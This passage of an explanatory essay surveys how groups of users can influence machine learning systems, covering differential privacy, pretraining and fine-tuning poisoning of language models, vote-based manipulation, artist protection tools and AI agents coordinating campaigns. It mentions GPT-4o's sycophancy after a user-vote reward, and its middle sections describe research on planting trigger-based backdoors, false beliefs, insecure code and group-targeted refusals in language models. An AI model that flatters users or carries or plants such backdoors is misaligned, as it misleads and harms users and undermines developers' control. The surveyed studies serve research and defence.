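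The experiments needed no such access. Solanki and colleagues had group members plant signals in résumés, photos, handwritten digits and a bank's marketing records by changing both features and labels. They measured the loss of influence by the increase in critical mass, the group size needed for nearly 100% success. In all four datasets, critical mass rose as privacy became stronger. They saw the same trend when they changed the clipping threshold.

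Privacy also made the provider's own model less accurate, by very different amounts. These are the accuracies with C set to the median strength of a record's push:

| Data | No privacy protection | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés (individual tags) | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

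Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company cannot use privacy protection to block a collective without making its model uncompetitive. This is convincing for the photos, where even weak protection lowered the model's performance by 25 percentage points, but much less so for the bank, where the strictest setting lowered it by only two. Banks and other institutions that make decisions from simple tables of personal data might be able to weaken a campaign with almost no loss of performance.

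### Privacy or influence

The conflict is hard to avoid, because a group needs the model to learn a rare pattern that comes from few people, and privacy protection is designed to keep the model from learning such patterns. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier findings that DP-SGD can also make models less accurate for minority groups. Training for privacy will therefore tend to weaken a small collective, while training for fairness may strengthen it, even if the provider doesn't know about the campaign.

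Users may still want the privacy protection. Solanki and colleagues describe a simple model in which stronger privacy makes a group harder to organise, because it needs more members, but makes those members less likely to be identified. With the arbitrary numbers they chose, the group does best at an intermediate level of privacy. They also suggest that people might join more readily if they believed the technique hid what they did.

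DP-SGD limits what someone can learn from the finished model, but the provider still trains on the original records and can read all of them. A freelancer therefore has some protection against a stranger extracting their résumé from the model, but none against the platform finding the dash and closing their account.

A company could also use privacy as a pretext for blocking collective action. Solanki and colleagues found no evidence that any company had adopted differential privacy for this purpose, though they cite cases in which large technology firms used privacy to justify excluding competitors. Motive would be hard to prove, since the same setting protects users and weakens their campaigns. A regulator that required strong differential privacy would weaken collectives just as much as a company that adopted it to block them.

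## 2025 and 2026: whether small groups can change large language models

The 2023 résumé experiment did not settle whether users would have to alter a thousand times as many résumés on a platform that held a thousand times as many. The answer determines whether a small group has any chance of changing a large language model, because developers train these models on so much web text that most campaigns could not write even 0.1% of it.

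People outside the company can add to a language model's training data at more than one stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from public websites, so a group can try to influence this stage by publishing text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example answers, and often train it further on people's ratings of its responses. If the provider uses its own users' ratings, a group can try to influence this later training by rating answers.

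### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the first route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The others, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach one narrow behavior, producing gibberish when a certain phrase appears.

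The plan failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of 260 billion.

If a group needed a constant share of the data, it would have to write more documents as datasets grew. The table compares the two possibilities, starting from the 250 documents that were enough for the smallest models. The last row is a hypothetical dataset far larger than any in the study.

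| Pretraining data | Documents needed at a constant share | Documents needed at a constant number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 310,000 | 250 |

The results for 260 billion tokens clearly favour the constant number. This can be reconciled with the 2023 theory, even though that theory measures groups by their share of the data. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, resistance comes from outsiders whose data already carry the signal. If nobody else uses the phrase, more web text adds no counterexamples, and the group needs only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern. But if one document in a million already contained the phrase, the number of competing documents would grow with the dataset, and the group would have to grow too. A constant number is therefore plausible for a unique signal, but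 not for a feature already common in other people's text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of altered examples needed to plant a response hardly changed. They also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of altered examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

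All of these responses are narrow and depend on a trigger. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that getting text into the training data is harder than writing enough of it.

### When ordinary data help

Adding ordinary data can even strengthen a planted response. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that went out of use after the 19th century. When Michael then asked general questions, the model answered like someone from the 19th century only 8% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users get modern bird names, the figure rose to 72% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

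Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let a be the weight that the model gives to the task (naming birds) and b the weight that it gives to the trigger (the name Michael). In the original 600 examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training requires only that

a + b = 1.

Training tends to link the old-fashioned answers to the task, which leaves b small. The ordinary examples have the task without the trigger or the old-fashioned answers, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1. General questions from Michael involve only the trigger, so they now get old-fashioned answers.

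All the résumés without the freelancers' dash would strengthen its effect in the same way, because the model can learn from them that the dash makes the difference. A group that tested its plan only on members' data might wrongly conclude that the plan would fail. But the ordinary data need to resemble the group's, since unrelated examples weakened the effect in some of the tests.

The group still needs a minimum number of examples. When the researchers repeated the bird experiment on another model with 100 old-fashioned examples in a dataset of the same size, the rate was 8%, compared with 77% for 600. The models were small and the experiments covered only fine-tuning, so the results don't show that extra web text has the same effect in pretraining.

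### What survives later training

Users only get to use a model after pretraining has been followed by training that turns it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their planted responses would survive that training, but they found that more training on ordinary text slowly weakened the switch to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put models of up to 4 billion parameters through the whole training process. They found that a fixed response to a trigger could survive if 0.1% of the pretraining text supported it, and that it survived more often in larger models. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the response appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even though the model had 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of how many a group would need to influence a finished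 assistant.

Attempts to instil a general preference worked less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, without any trigger. They wrote short texts in the style of online comments, which made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence praising the favoured company. The table shows the increase in this rate over models trained without the comments.

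| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 260 million parameters | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

For the largest model, pretraining raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%, but fine-tuning removed most of the gain. The remaining 2.6 points could easily be chance, since each of the three rivalries had only 20 test pairs. Comments written as plain text, without labels marking the question and answer, had no positive effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

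Larger models thus kept more of a fixed response but less of a general preference, possibly because fine-tuning examples almost never contain a rare trigger and so do little to change the response to it. A preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes directly. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

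Graf and colleagues also estimated how much posted text would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. Software that extracts the text of a page kept about 72% of the comments they inserted into stored copies, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of one openly documented dataset. The probability that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

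0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of the loss comes from pages that have no comments, and a company with stricter filters would discard more. The researchers simulated the attempts to avoid disturbing real websites, so they did not test whether site owners would delete the comments.

### Votes from users

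Rating an answer takes much less work than publishing thousands of pages, and users' ratings have already helped to change a widely used model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it started the release.

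These votes came from a very large number of people, and nobody had organised them. The episode shows that feedback can affect how a model treats everyone, but it does not show that a few people could have this effect. The change also did not serve users well, even though the votes were their own. People often like an agreeable answer when they read it, even if they would not choose a model that always agrees with them.

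In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a single user could do by writing prompts and voting on the answers. They assumed that the user could not write the answers, see the training data or change the model in any other way, and that the provider trains directly on the votes. They simulated such a provider with open models of about 7 billion parameters and used a public collection of ratings to represent everyone else's feedback.

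In one test, the user tried to convince the model that an invented animal existed. The user's votes made up 200 of the 2,000 training examples. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the prompts the user had written.

When asked openly what the animal was, the model usually gave its normal answer, so it had not adopted the belief in any deeper sense. Even when the user supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the open answers contained the false claim. With 200 examples of computer code, however, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it something new.

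That may help users who want a model to do more of something it already does, such as explaining its refusals. Hillel and colleagues tested only harmful or false content, though, so nobody knows whether a few hundred votes would be enough to change this kind of behaviour.

Here too, the number of examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 of the user's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues think the user's votes all move the model in the same direction, while other people's votes concern different matters and don't counteract them. The effect would presumably be weaker if other users voted the opposite way on the same questions.

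The result also depends on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. When the researchers switched to DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect on forced choices fell to about 11%. They describe the two results as comparable, but the gap is large enough that a group could not count on success without knowing how the provider trains its model.

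*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some existing methods for combining raters' preferences give raters a reason to misreport them. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses an example in which a rater who disagrees with all the others exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about. This shows that the methods offer no general protection against manipulation, but it doesn't show that manipulation is likely to work on a real system.

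Real providers also process feedback in ways that the simulation left out. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that starts with billions of tokens of user interactions. The signal is noisy, so the company needs large batches to make progress, and it tests each new version before releasing it. A group could see the effect of its actions within a day, but a few hundred votes might be too few to have a noticeable effect.

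Cursor is also exploring models for particular organisations or types of work. A small group of employees could supply much of the feedback for a model trained only on their organisation, so they might be able to change its general habits as well as rare responses. Jackson and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Changing how a model treats a class of people

Most users would gain little from a phrase that triggers gibberish. Job applicants with career breaks, for instance, might want a screening model to stop marking them down. The change would have to work on résumés without a trigger phrase, including those of applicants who had never heard of the campaign.

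Experiments have shown that a small amount of fine-tuning data can change how a model treats a class of people, but for the worse. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes attempts to make models refuse requests connected with groups such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party. Altering 2% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, or about 200, produced a refusal rate of 68%. The study measured bias by the demographic parity difference,

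ΔDP = |(share of group A with a good outcome) − (share of group B with a good outcome)|,

which reached about 66 percentage points. When the researchers limited the refusals to particular contexts, 0.2% of the data was enough.

Models differ in how easily they pick up such a bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) examined responses to African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. As the researchers altered more of the training data, one model's responses to the dialect became much more toxic. Another model's responses changed noticeably only when they altered 1.31% of the data, the largest share they tested.

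A bias can also affect answers to everyone. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers taught a model to insert advertising for an invented organisation into its answers. They used 50 altered examples, or 0.5% of the training set, for advertising on any subject, and 25 for a version restricted to a chosen target. They also examined how such biases spread to smaller models trained on the first model's answers.

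All three studies placed altered examples directly in the training data, which takes much more access than posting comments or voting on answers. They also made models worse, and improving one may be harder. A model can learn to refuse a group's requests as one simple rule, but treating applicants with career breaks fairly takes many judgements about their experience and skills. If ordinary hiring records link career breaks to rejection, every additional record strengthens that link. The group would then need enough examples to outweigh other people's data, as in the fraction-based theory of erasing a signal, so a fixed number would not be enough.

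Users of an institutional system may have better access to its training data than people who try to influence a general chatbot. If a freelance marketplace fine-tunes a language model on its members' résumés, those members already write part of the training data, but they may have no control over the labels, such as which applicants a client hired.

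## 2025 and 2026: collective action to correct errors and protect users

Job applicants with career breaks would need to erase a signal. This looks hard for a small group, but the first practical method appeared in 2025. Researchers have also studied users who promote neglected content, artists who try to keep image models from copying them, and people whose photos an already trained model keeps mislabelling.

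### Relabelling to reduce bias

In *Fairness for the People, by the People* (2025), Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to recognise skills in résumés. Most people in the training data have degrees, so the model misses the skills of a minority who learned on the job. Members of this minority can describe their experience differently, for instance by presenting shop work as sales, or shift supervision as management. If the company takes its training labels from these descriptions, its next model may rely less on degrees.

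Only the minority takes part, since other users may not want to give up an advantage. Members leave their features alone, and some of them change an unfavourable label to a favourable one. Ideally, these would be the people who would have had the favourable label if they had belonged to the majority. Nobody can observe that, so Ben-Dov and colleagues tested three ways to estimate it:

- The group trains its own model on the majority's data alone and applies it to its members.
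- For each member, the group finds the most similar people in the majority and counts how many have the favourable label.
- The group measures how similar each member is to the nearest majority users who have that label.

The members with the highest scores then change their labels, up to a number the group has chosen.

The researchers mainly measured unfairness by comparing the model's errors in the two groups:

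unfairness = ½ (|TPR₁ − TPR₀| + |FPR₁ − FPR₀|).

TPR is the share of people with a favourable true label who also get that label from the model, FPR is the share of other people who get it by mistake, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the minority and the majority. If a model correctly labels 80% of skilled people in the majority but only 60% in the minority, and FPR is the same in both groups, its unfairness is 0.1.

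In a small example, changing 66 labels reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.03, while the error rate stayed at 15%. The main experiments used six datasets, including records of criminal defendants in Florida, US census data on income, and online comments that mention Christians or Muslims. Unfairness fell as the group grew, until about 30% of the minority took part. If the minority made up a tenth of all users, that would be 3% of the total.

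The loss of accuracy was small. Charts by Ben-Dov and colleagues show unfairness on the Florida data falling from roughly 0.2 to 0.1 while the error rate stayed around 34%. On the income data, unfairness fell from roughly 0.15 to 0.05 and the error rate rose by about half a percentage point. The group could achieve a similar balance of fairness and accuracy with data from only ten people in the majority, though it had to change more labels.

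Relabelling did not remove all the unfairness. Ben-Dov and colleagues describe an artificial case in which every member of the minority claims the favourable label, but unfairness still approaches 0.5 because the much larger majority determines what the model learns. A company that changes its own training or predictions can reduce unfairness to zero, but doing so made the model far less accurate in the experiments. Where the loss of accuracy was small, the minority reduced unfairness about as much as the company could.

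Changing too many labels made unfairness rise again, because the model began to treat the majority unfairly. Choosing the wrong people also weakens the group. If members pick the wrong label with probability ρ, the guarantee for an ideal classifier becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − 2((1 − α)/α) · τ/(1 − 2ρ),

where τ again measures how much the feature affects the labels. An error rate of 25% doubles the shortfall from complete success, and at 50% the guarantee disappears.

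The main doubt is whether people can change the labels that matter. Ben-Dov and colleagues suggest that patients could report lasting pain instead of saying they are fine, and that borrowers could report rent they have paid as repaid loans. Such reports give the company true information it lacked. In the experiments, however, the researchers switched recorded outcomes, such as a person's income or whether a defendant reoffended, which real people could not alter. False labels can also do harm. A model that learns from exaggerated claims of skill may send people to jobs they can't do.

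Unlike the freelancers' dash, this method can help people who do nothing, because the model treats the whole minority differently, including those who have never heard of the campaign. That suits a campaign meant to protect people, but it also means that members gain no more than free riders. Ben-Dov and colleagues cite research in which people joined campaigns for their own minority after their community or the media encouraged them to.

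### Promoting content that a recommender neglects

Members of the majority sometimes do want to help. TikTok users have organised to watch, like and comment on posts by Black creators and about books by marginalised authors, which they believed the app was suppressing. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. The researchers then used game theory to study when such campaigns work.

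In the paper's model, every user has a true level of interest in every item, but can show more interest than they feel. The platform cannot learn everyone's tastes in full. It keeps only the patterns in users' behaviour that are at least as strong as a threshold t, and recommends to each user the item that seems to suit them best. If a minority likes entirely different items from the majority, its tastes may fall below the threshold. The majority then gets its favourites, while the minority gets popular items it doesn't want.

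Suppose that m members of the majority each pretend to have an interest of η in a niche item, and that the item's real fans like nothing else. The campaign is guaranteed to work if η is lower than every majority user's interest in their own favourite and

t² < min(σ², η²m + F) − η√n · A.

F is the sum of the fans' squared ratings, σ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, and n is the number of popular items. A is the largest total rating the members give any one popular item.

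In an invented example, 100 popular items have 1,000 fans each, and 100 other people like only one niche item. Everyone rates their favourite at 5 and everything else at 0. The niche pattern has a strength of √(100 × 5²) = 50, and each popular pattern has a strength of about 158. If t is 100, the platform drops the niche item. Then 2,600 mainstream users, 26 from each set of fans, rate the niche item at 2. The right-hand side becomes 12,900 − 2,600 = 10,300, which exceeds t² = 10,000. The niche fans now get their item, and those mainstream users still get their own favourites because 2 is less than 5.

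This required only 2.6% of the majority, but the members' tastes were spread evenly. If they were fans of only ten popular items, the last term would be ten times as large and there would be no guarantee. The platform might then treat the niche item as part of those fans' taste. A campaign should recruit from many audiences and not exaggerate so much that its members start getting the niche item.

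Under these conditions, the campaign helps the niche fans and gives nobody a worse recommendation. Fedorova and colleagues show that the platform also gains, whether it values accurate recommendations or total engagement. The gain in engagement follows almost by definition, since they count pretended interest as engagement. Advertisers might disagree, as they did about AdNauseam's false clicks. The model also leaves out the time members spend on content they don't enjoy.

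For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a small language model on the reading histories of 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. The model picked two of four new young-adult books for each user. The campaign promoted ten niche authors, and 80% of the users who liked the most popular books took part. Each participant added a new book by one of the ten authors to their shelf and engaged with older books by one, three or seven of the authors.

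Before the campaign, when the alternatives were by popular authors, the model recommended these authors' new books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had chosen them, depending on the author. Afterwards, it recommended them to at least 90% of those readers for every author. For Edwidge Danticat, the number rose from 1 of 15 readers to 14. Engaging with seven authors worked no better than engaging with one.

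The share of users for whom the model picked at least one right book fell by no more than 0.2%. This is a lenient measure, because random guessing would succeed five times in six. The wrong options were also random books, so they would rarely include the promoted ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the model began to recommend those books to people who didn't want them. Fedorova and colleagues expect that a group much smaller than 80% would be enough, but they did not test one because retraining the model was expensive.

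### Glaze and Nightshade

Unlike Goodreads and its users, who both want good recommendations, artists and the people who copy their style have opposed interests, so any protection has to survive attempts to remove it. Anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image model to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze, a free program released in March 2023, makes small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a model trained on it learns a different style.

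Nightshade came later and has a more aggressive purpose. It corrupts training by making a model associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). *Nightshade* (2023) presents this as a way to deter companies from collecting pictures without consent. A company that ignored artists' requests would risk damaging its model. If it detected and discarded the altered pictures, the artists would still get what they wanted. People have downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

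*Glaze* (2023), the original paper on the tool, warned that Glaze might not withstand future methods and that forgers could use pictures published before the tool's release. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that Glaze did not withstand methods that already existed. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they tried to remove the protection from 18 pictures, fine-tuned an image model on the results, and compared its output with that of a model trained on unprotected pictures.

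Crowdworkers judged which image was better and which was closer to the artist's style. Preferring the output from protected pictures half the time would mean the protection had no effect. The most effective countermeasure was to add random noise to each picture and then run it through a standard program for enlarging images. With it, the median preference for output from protected pictures was above 40% for all three tools. Even when the researchers did nothing to remove Glaze, people preferred the output from protected pictures about 30% of the time, while the original evaluation of Glaze had implied at most 10%.

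The judges were crowdworkers, as most artists were reluctant to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. But crowdworkers may resemble the customers an artist could lose to a forger. Results varied a lot between artists, who had no way to check how well the tools protected them. The tools also slightly degrade the published work, and an artist who trusts them may publish more than is wise.

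Glaze's developers released a new version to counter these methods, and others then found new ways to remove the protection. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a system on publicly available examples of altered pictures. The University of Cambridge reports that the system detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed it. This undermines Nightshade as a deterrent, because a company that can clean the pictures no longer has to discard them. By February 2026, removing such protections no longer required a specially trained system. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how ordinary image models, given a simple text instruction, removed protections in eight case studies covering six schemes.

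Better software cannot fully solve this problem, because the artist has to act first. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can't update its protection, but that person can wait for a better model or a new way to remove the protection. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to tools that alter photos to defeat face recognition, and added that a company can also train on photos it collected before people began using such tools. An artist can protect new work with the latest version of Glaze, but copies of older work will still circulate.

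The objection applies less to a freelance marketplace that retrains its model on current résumés. Freelancers can edit their résumés before each retraining, and they only need those edits to affect the next model. They still depend on the company to retrain.

### Correcting a finished model's errors

Deployment-time action avoids this dependence because users can wait until the provider has chosen a model, then adapt to it. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes a hypothetical photo-sharing site that labels every picture automatically and uses the labels for search. The labels are usually right, but the model does badly on some kinds of picture, so people who post those reach a smaller audience. These users know what their photos show and want the site to label them correctly.

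They first pool their access to the model. Each member submits some public images and records the probabilities that the model gives to each label. The group uses these answers to train five copies that imitate the site's model, including its mistakes. It can then examine the copies freely without sending any more queries. For each label y that the site often misses, the group looks for one small change to the pixels, δ, that makes the copies more likely to give that label:

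δ_y = arg min L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

Here f is the average prediction of the five copies and L is their loss, averaged over the images x that they associate with y. Members add δ_y to their own photos of that kind before uploading them. The same δ_y has to work for every such photo, so anyone can reuse it.

Bhange and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of small photos and a collection of 108,501 faces. They tried to improve accuracy on either the 10% of categories where the model did worst or categories they had deliberately made rare in its training data. Accuracy improved in most settings with as few as 500 queries. The group didn't need to know how the site had built its model, since copies of a small model also worked when the site's model was larger.

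The researchers also compared pooling with the efforts of 1,000 users acting alone. Each of these users repeatedly altered one photo and checked the site's answer until the label was right or they reached a limit on queries. The table shows the results for photos in 100 categories:

| Query limit per user | Accuracy, acting alone | Accuracy, pooling | Total queries, acting alone | Total queries, pooling |
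|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | about 92,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 67.8% | 72.1% | about 779,000 | about 2,600 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | about 1.5 million | about 14,300 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | about 2.3 million | 22,000 |

With a limit of 100 queries, five members could do all the work for 1,000 people. Pooling never got beyond about 83%, because one change cannot suit every photo in a category. A user with a high enough query limit therefore does better alone.

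The comparison favours pooling partly because the individual users had an inefficient method. With a better one, they reached 79.4% accuracy on 100 queries each. A group then needed 83 members to match that accuracy, and its total number of queries was about a ninth of the individuals' total, up from less than a hundredth. The group also benefited from having images from the same collection as the site model's training data. A real group might have to use less similar images.

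Free riding is less of a problem here than in most campaigns, because a few people can do all the work and others can use the result without weakening it. The larger risk is dishonest use. The change pushes the model towards a label whether or not that label is true, and the site's operators cannot tell from the change itself whether it is. For the two collections of small photos, the change worked much better on pictures that belonged to the category. But for the model that predicted gender from faces, it also produced the chosen label on 65% to 85% of the faces to which that label didn't apply.

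That model also shows why better accuracy may not be what people need. Bhange and colleagues cite critics who argue that software that assigns gender based on faces harms transgender and non-binary people even when it performs well by its own standard. Those users might prefer to opt out, or to pool their queries as evidence for an audit.

Acting last does not give the group a permanent advantage either. The provider can replace its model, and members may then have to pay for new queries and calculate new changes. The provider can also make the model less sensitive to small alterations. In the experiments, this reduced the benefit but did not remove it, and it made the model less accurate on the categories the group was trying to help.

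The method works for people who submit their own data to a model and want a better answer. It cannot protect artists, because a forger runs the image model without any input from the artist.

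## 2026: what changes when AI agents do the coordinating

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers altered the data themselves, usually with a script. A real group has to find hundreds or thousands of people, explain the plan to them and rely on them to carry it out. By late 2026, millions of people had AI agents that could take over much of this work.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as software that "proactively helps people meet their goals". It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

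According to Meta's figures for October 21, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the Muse agent, a quarter of them used it daily, and shopping was the most common use. *Get An Agent Who Works For You* (Battelle, 2026) describes two competitors: a new version of Apple's Siri that can fetch a user's data from other companies' apps, and Amazon agents that work only on Amazon's own sites.

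An agent that can book a trip can probably also put a dash in a résumé, add a song to a playlist or refuse a delivery order. Whether it would do so against a company's wishes depends partly on who controls it. Meta's Muse is what Kapoor and colleagues call a platform agent, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

In 2025, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar proposed an alternative, the agent advocate, which would represent only its user. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user could see and control what it did. They think this requires publicly available AI models and computing power, open technical standards, and regulators who stop platforms from shutting such agents out. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for agents that work mainly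 on the user's device.

Joint action is a small part of the 2025 proposal. Kapoor and colleagues write that collective action by users "does not happen because it is too effortful", and that agent advocates could take on some of the effort. They concede that loyal agents would not solve collective action problems among the agents. Human groups have also faced obstacles other than effort, and agents would help with some of these much more than with free riding.

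### Recruitment and follow-through

Transaction costs are what economists call the work of finding partners, negotiating and checking that everyone keeps to a deal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically and lead people to attempt things that used to be too much trouble. A campaign takes similar work. Few freelancers would spend an evening on a plan that might earn them $20, but an agent could read the plan, check whether its user would benefit and ask for permission in a few seconds.

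The agents would need a way to reach each other. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, but it is meant to connect customers' agents with businesses' agents. A group of users could use email or a public web page instead.

Agents could make the biggest difference after people have joined. Suppose that a platform has a million users and that one in a thousand already has the group's signal. By the 2023 formula, the group is guaranteed 90% success if about 9,900 accounts act. If only a fraction r of its recruits follow through, it must recruit 9,900/r people:

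| Who carries out the plan | Assumed follow-through | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Members themselves | 40% | 24,750 |
| Members' agents | 95% | about 10,400 |

Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for a campaign of this kind. If they are roughly right, agents would reduce the number of recruits by more than half.

The group would still have to persuade 10,400 people. The 10 million people who had set up Muse were about 2.6% of the population of the United States and Canada. At the same rate of adoption, a platform with a million users would have about 26,000 Muse users, and 40% of them would have to join. With a signal that only one person in 10,000 already has, the group would need about 1,000 acting accounts, or roughly 4% of the Muse users. Choosing a rare signal therefore matters even more with agents, because people still have to be interested enough to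 join even when agents do the work for them.

### Mistakes and missing data

Software would also make fewer careless mistakes than the members in Karan and colleagues' experiment, but its mistakes would be less independent because every copy of the same model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Agents could also help members pool their records. People seldom have their own data to hand, but an agent on a user's device could search it. To estimate how common the dash is, each agent would need to report only whether its user's résumé contains one. This fits Zhang and colleagues' principle that an agent should disclose as little as possible. The estimate could still be wrong, because people who use agents may write their résumés differently from people who don't.

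Agents could also help rival groups avoid conflicts. Kapoor and colleagues want independent clearinghouses to supervise dealings between agents and protect users from fraud and collusion. A clearinghouse could be the trusted third party that Battiloro and colleagues suggested for comparing groups' plans, but it might equally forbid the groups' campaigns as a form of collusion.

### Free riding

Reducing the burden of joining, which includes the risk of losing an account, can make some campaigns worth joining even if γ, the fraction of the benefit that outsiders get without joining, stays the same. Under the 2023 joining condition, a freelancer should never join if the burden is 0.1 and outsiders get nine tenths of the benefit. If an agent reduced the burden to 0.02, joining would be worthwhile once the group's success exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But reducing the burden can't help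 when outsiders gain as much as members.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make commitments easier to enforce. A freelancer's agent could promise to add the dash once 9,900 others have made the same promise. This would protect members from joining a campaign that never gets big enough. But someone who expects the others to sign up anyway would still do better by staying out.

There is little reason to think language models are naturally more cooperative than people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced people with a language model in a large, repeated social dilemma. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the people.

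An agent's behaviour also depends on what its owner tells it to do. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), researchers ask models to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, then simulate users who copy whichever combination of model and attitude earns more. Real users could likewise switch to selfish agents if those earned more from a campaign, and the coordinated group would then shrink.

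### One adviser for both sides

Agents might cooperate without any agreement if the same model advises many of them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model in which a few AI companies each advise many clients, who follow the advice exactly. The clients meet at random to play a game without knowing which company advises the others. Each company chooses its instructions to maximise its own clients' total payoff.

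One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. These are the payoffs for one player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2 | −5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | −4 |

Players who decide for themselves all defect and get −4. Now suppose that one company advises 90% of the players and a second company advises the rest. Clients of the large company mostly meet each other, so its best policy is to tell them all to cooperate. Clients of the small company mostly meet cooperators, so its best policy is to tell them all to defect. The average payoffs are

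large company's clients: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3

small company's clients: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

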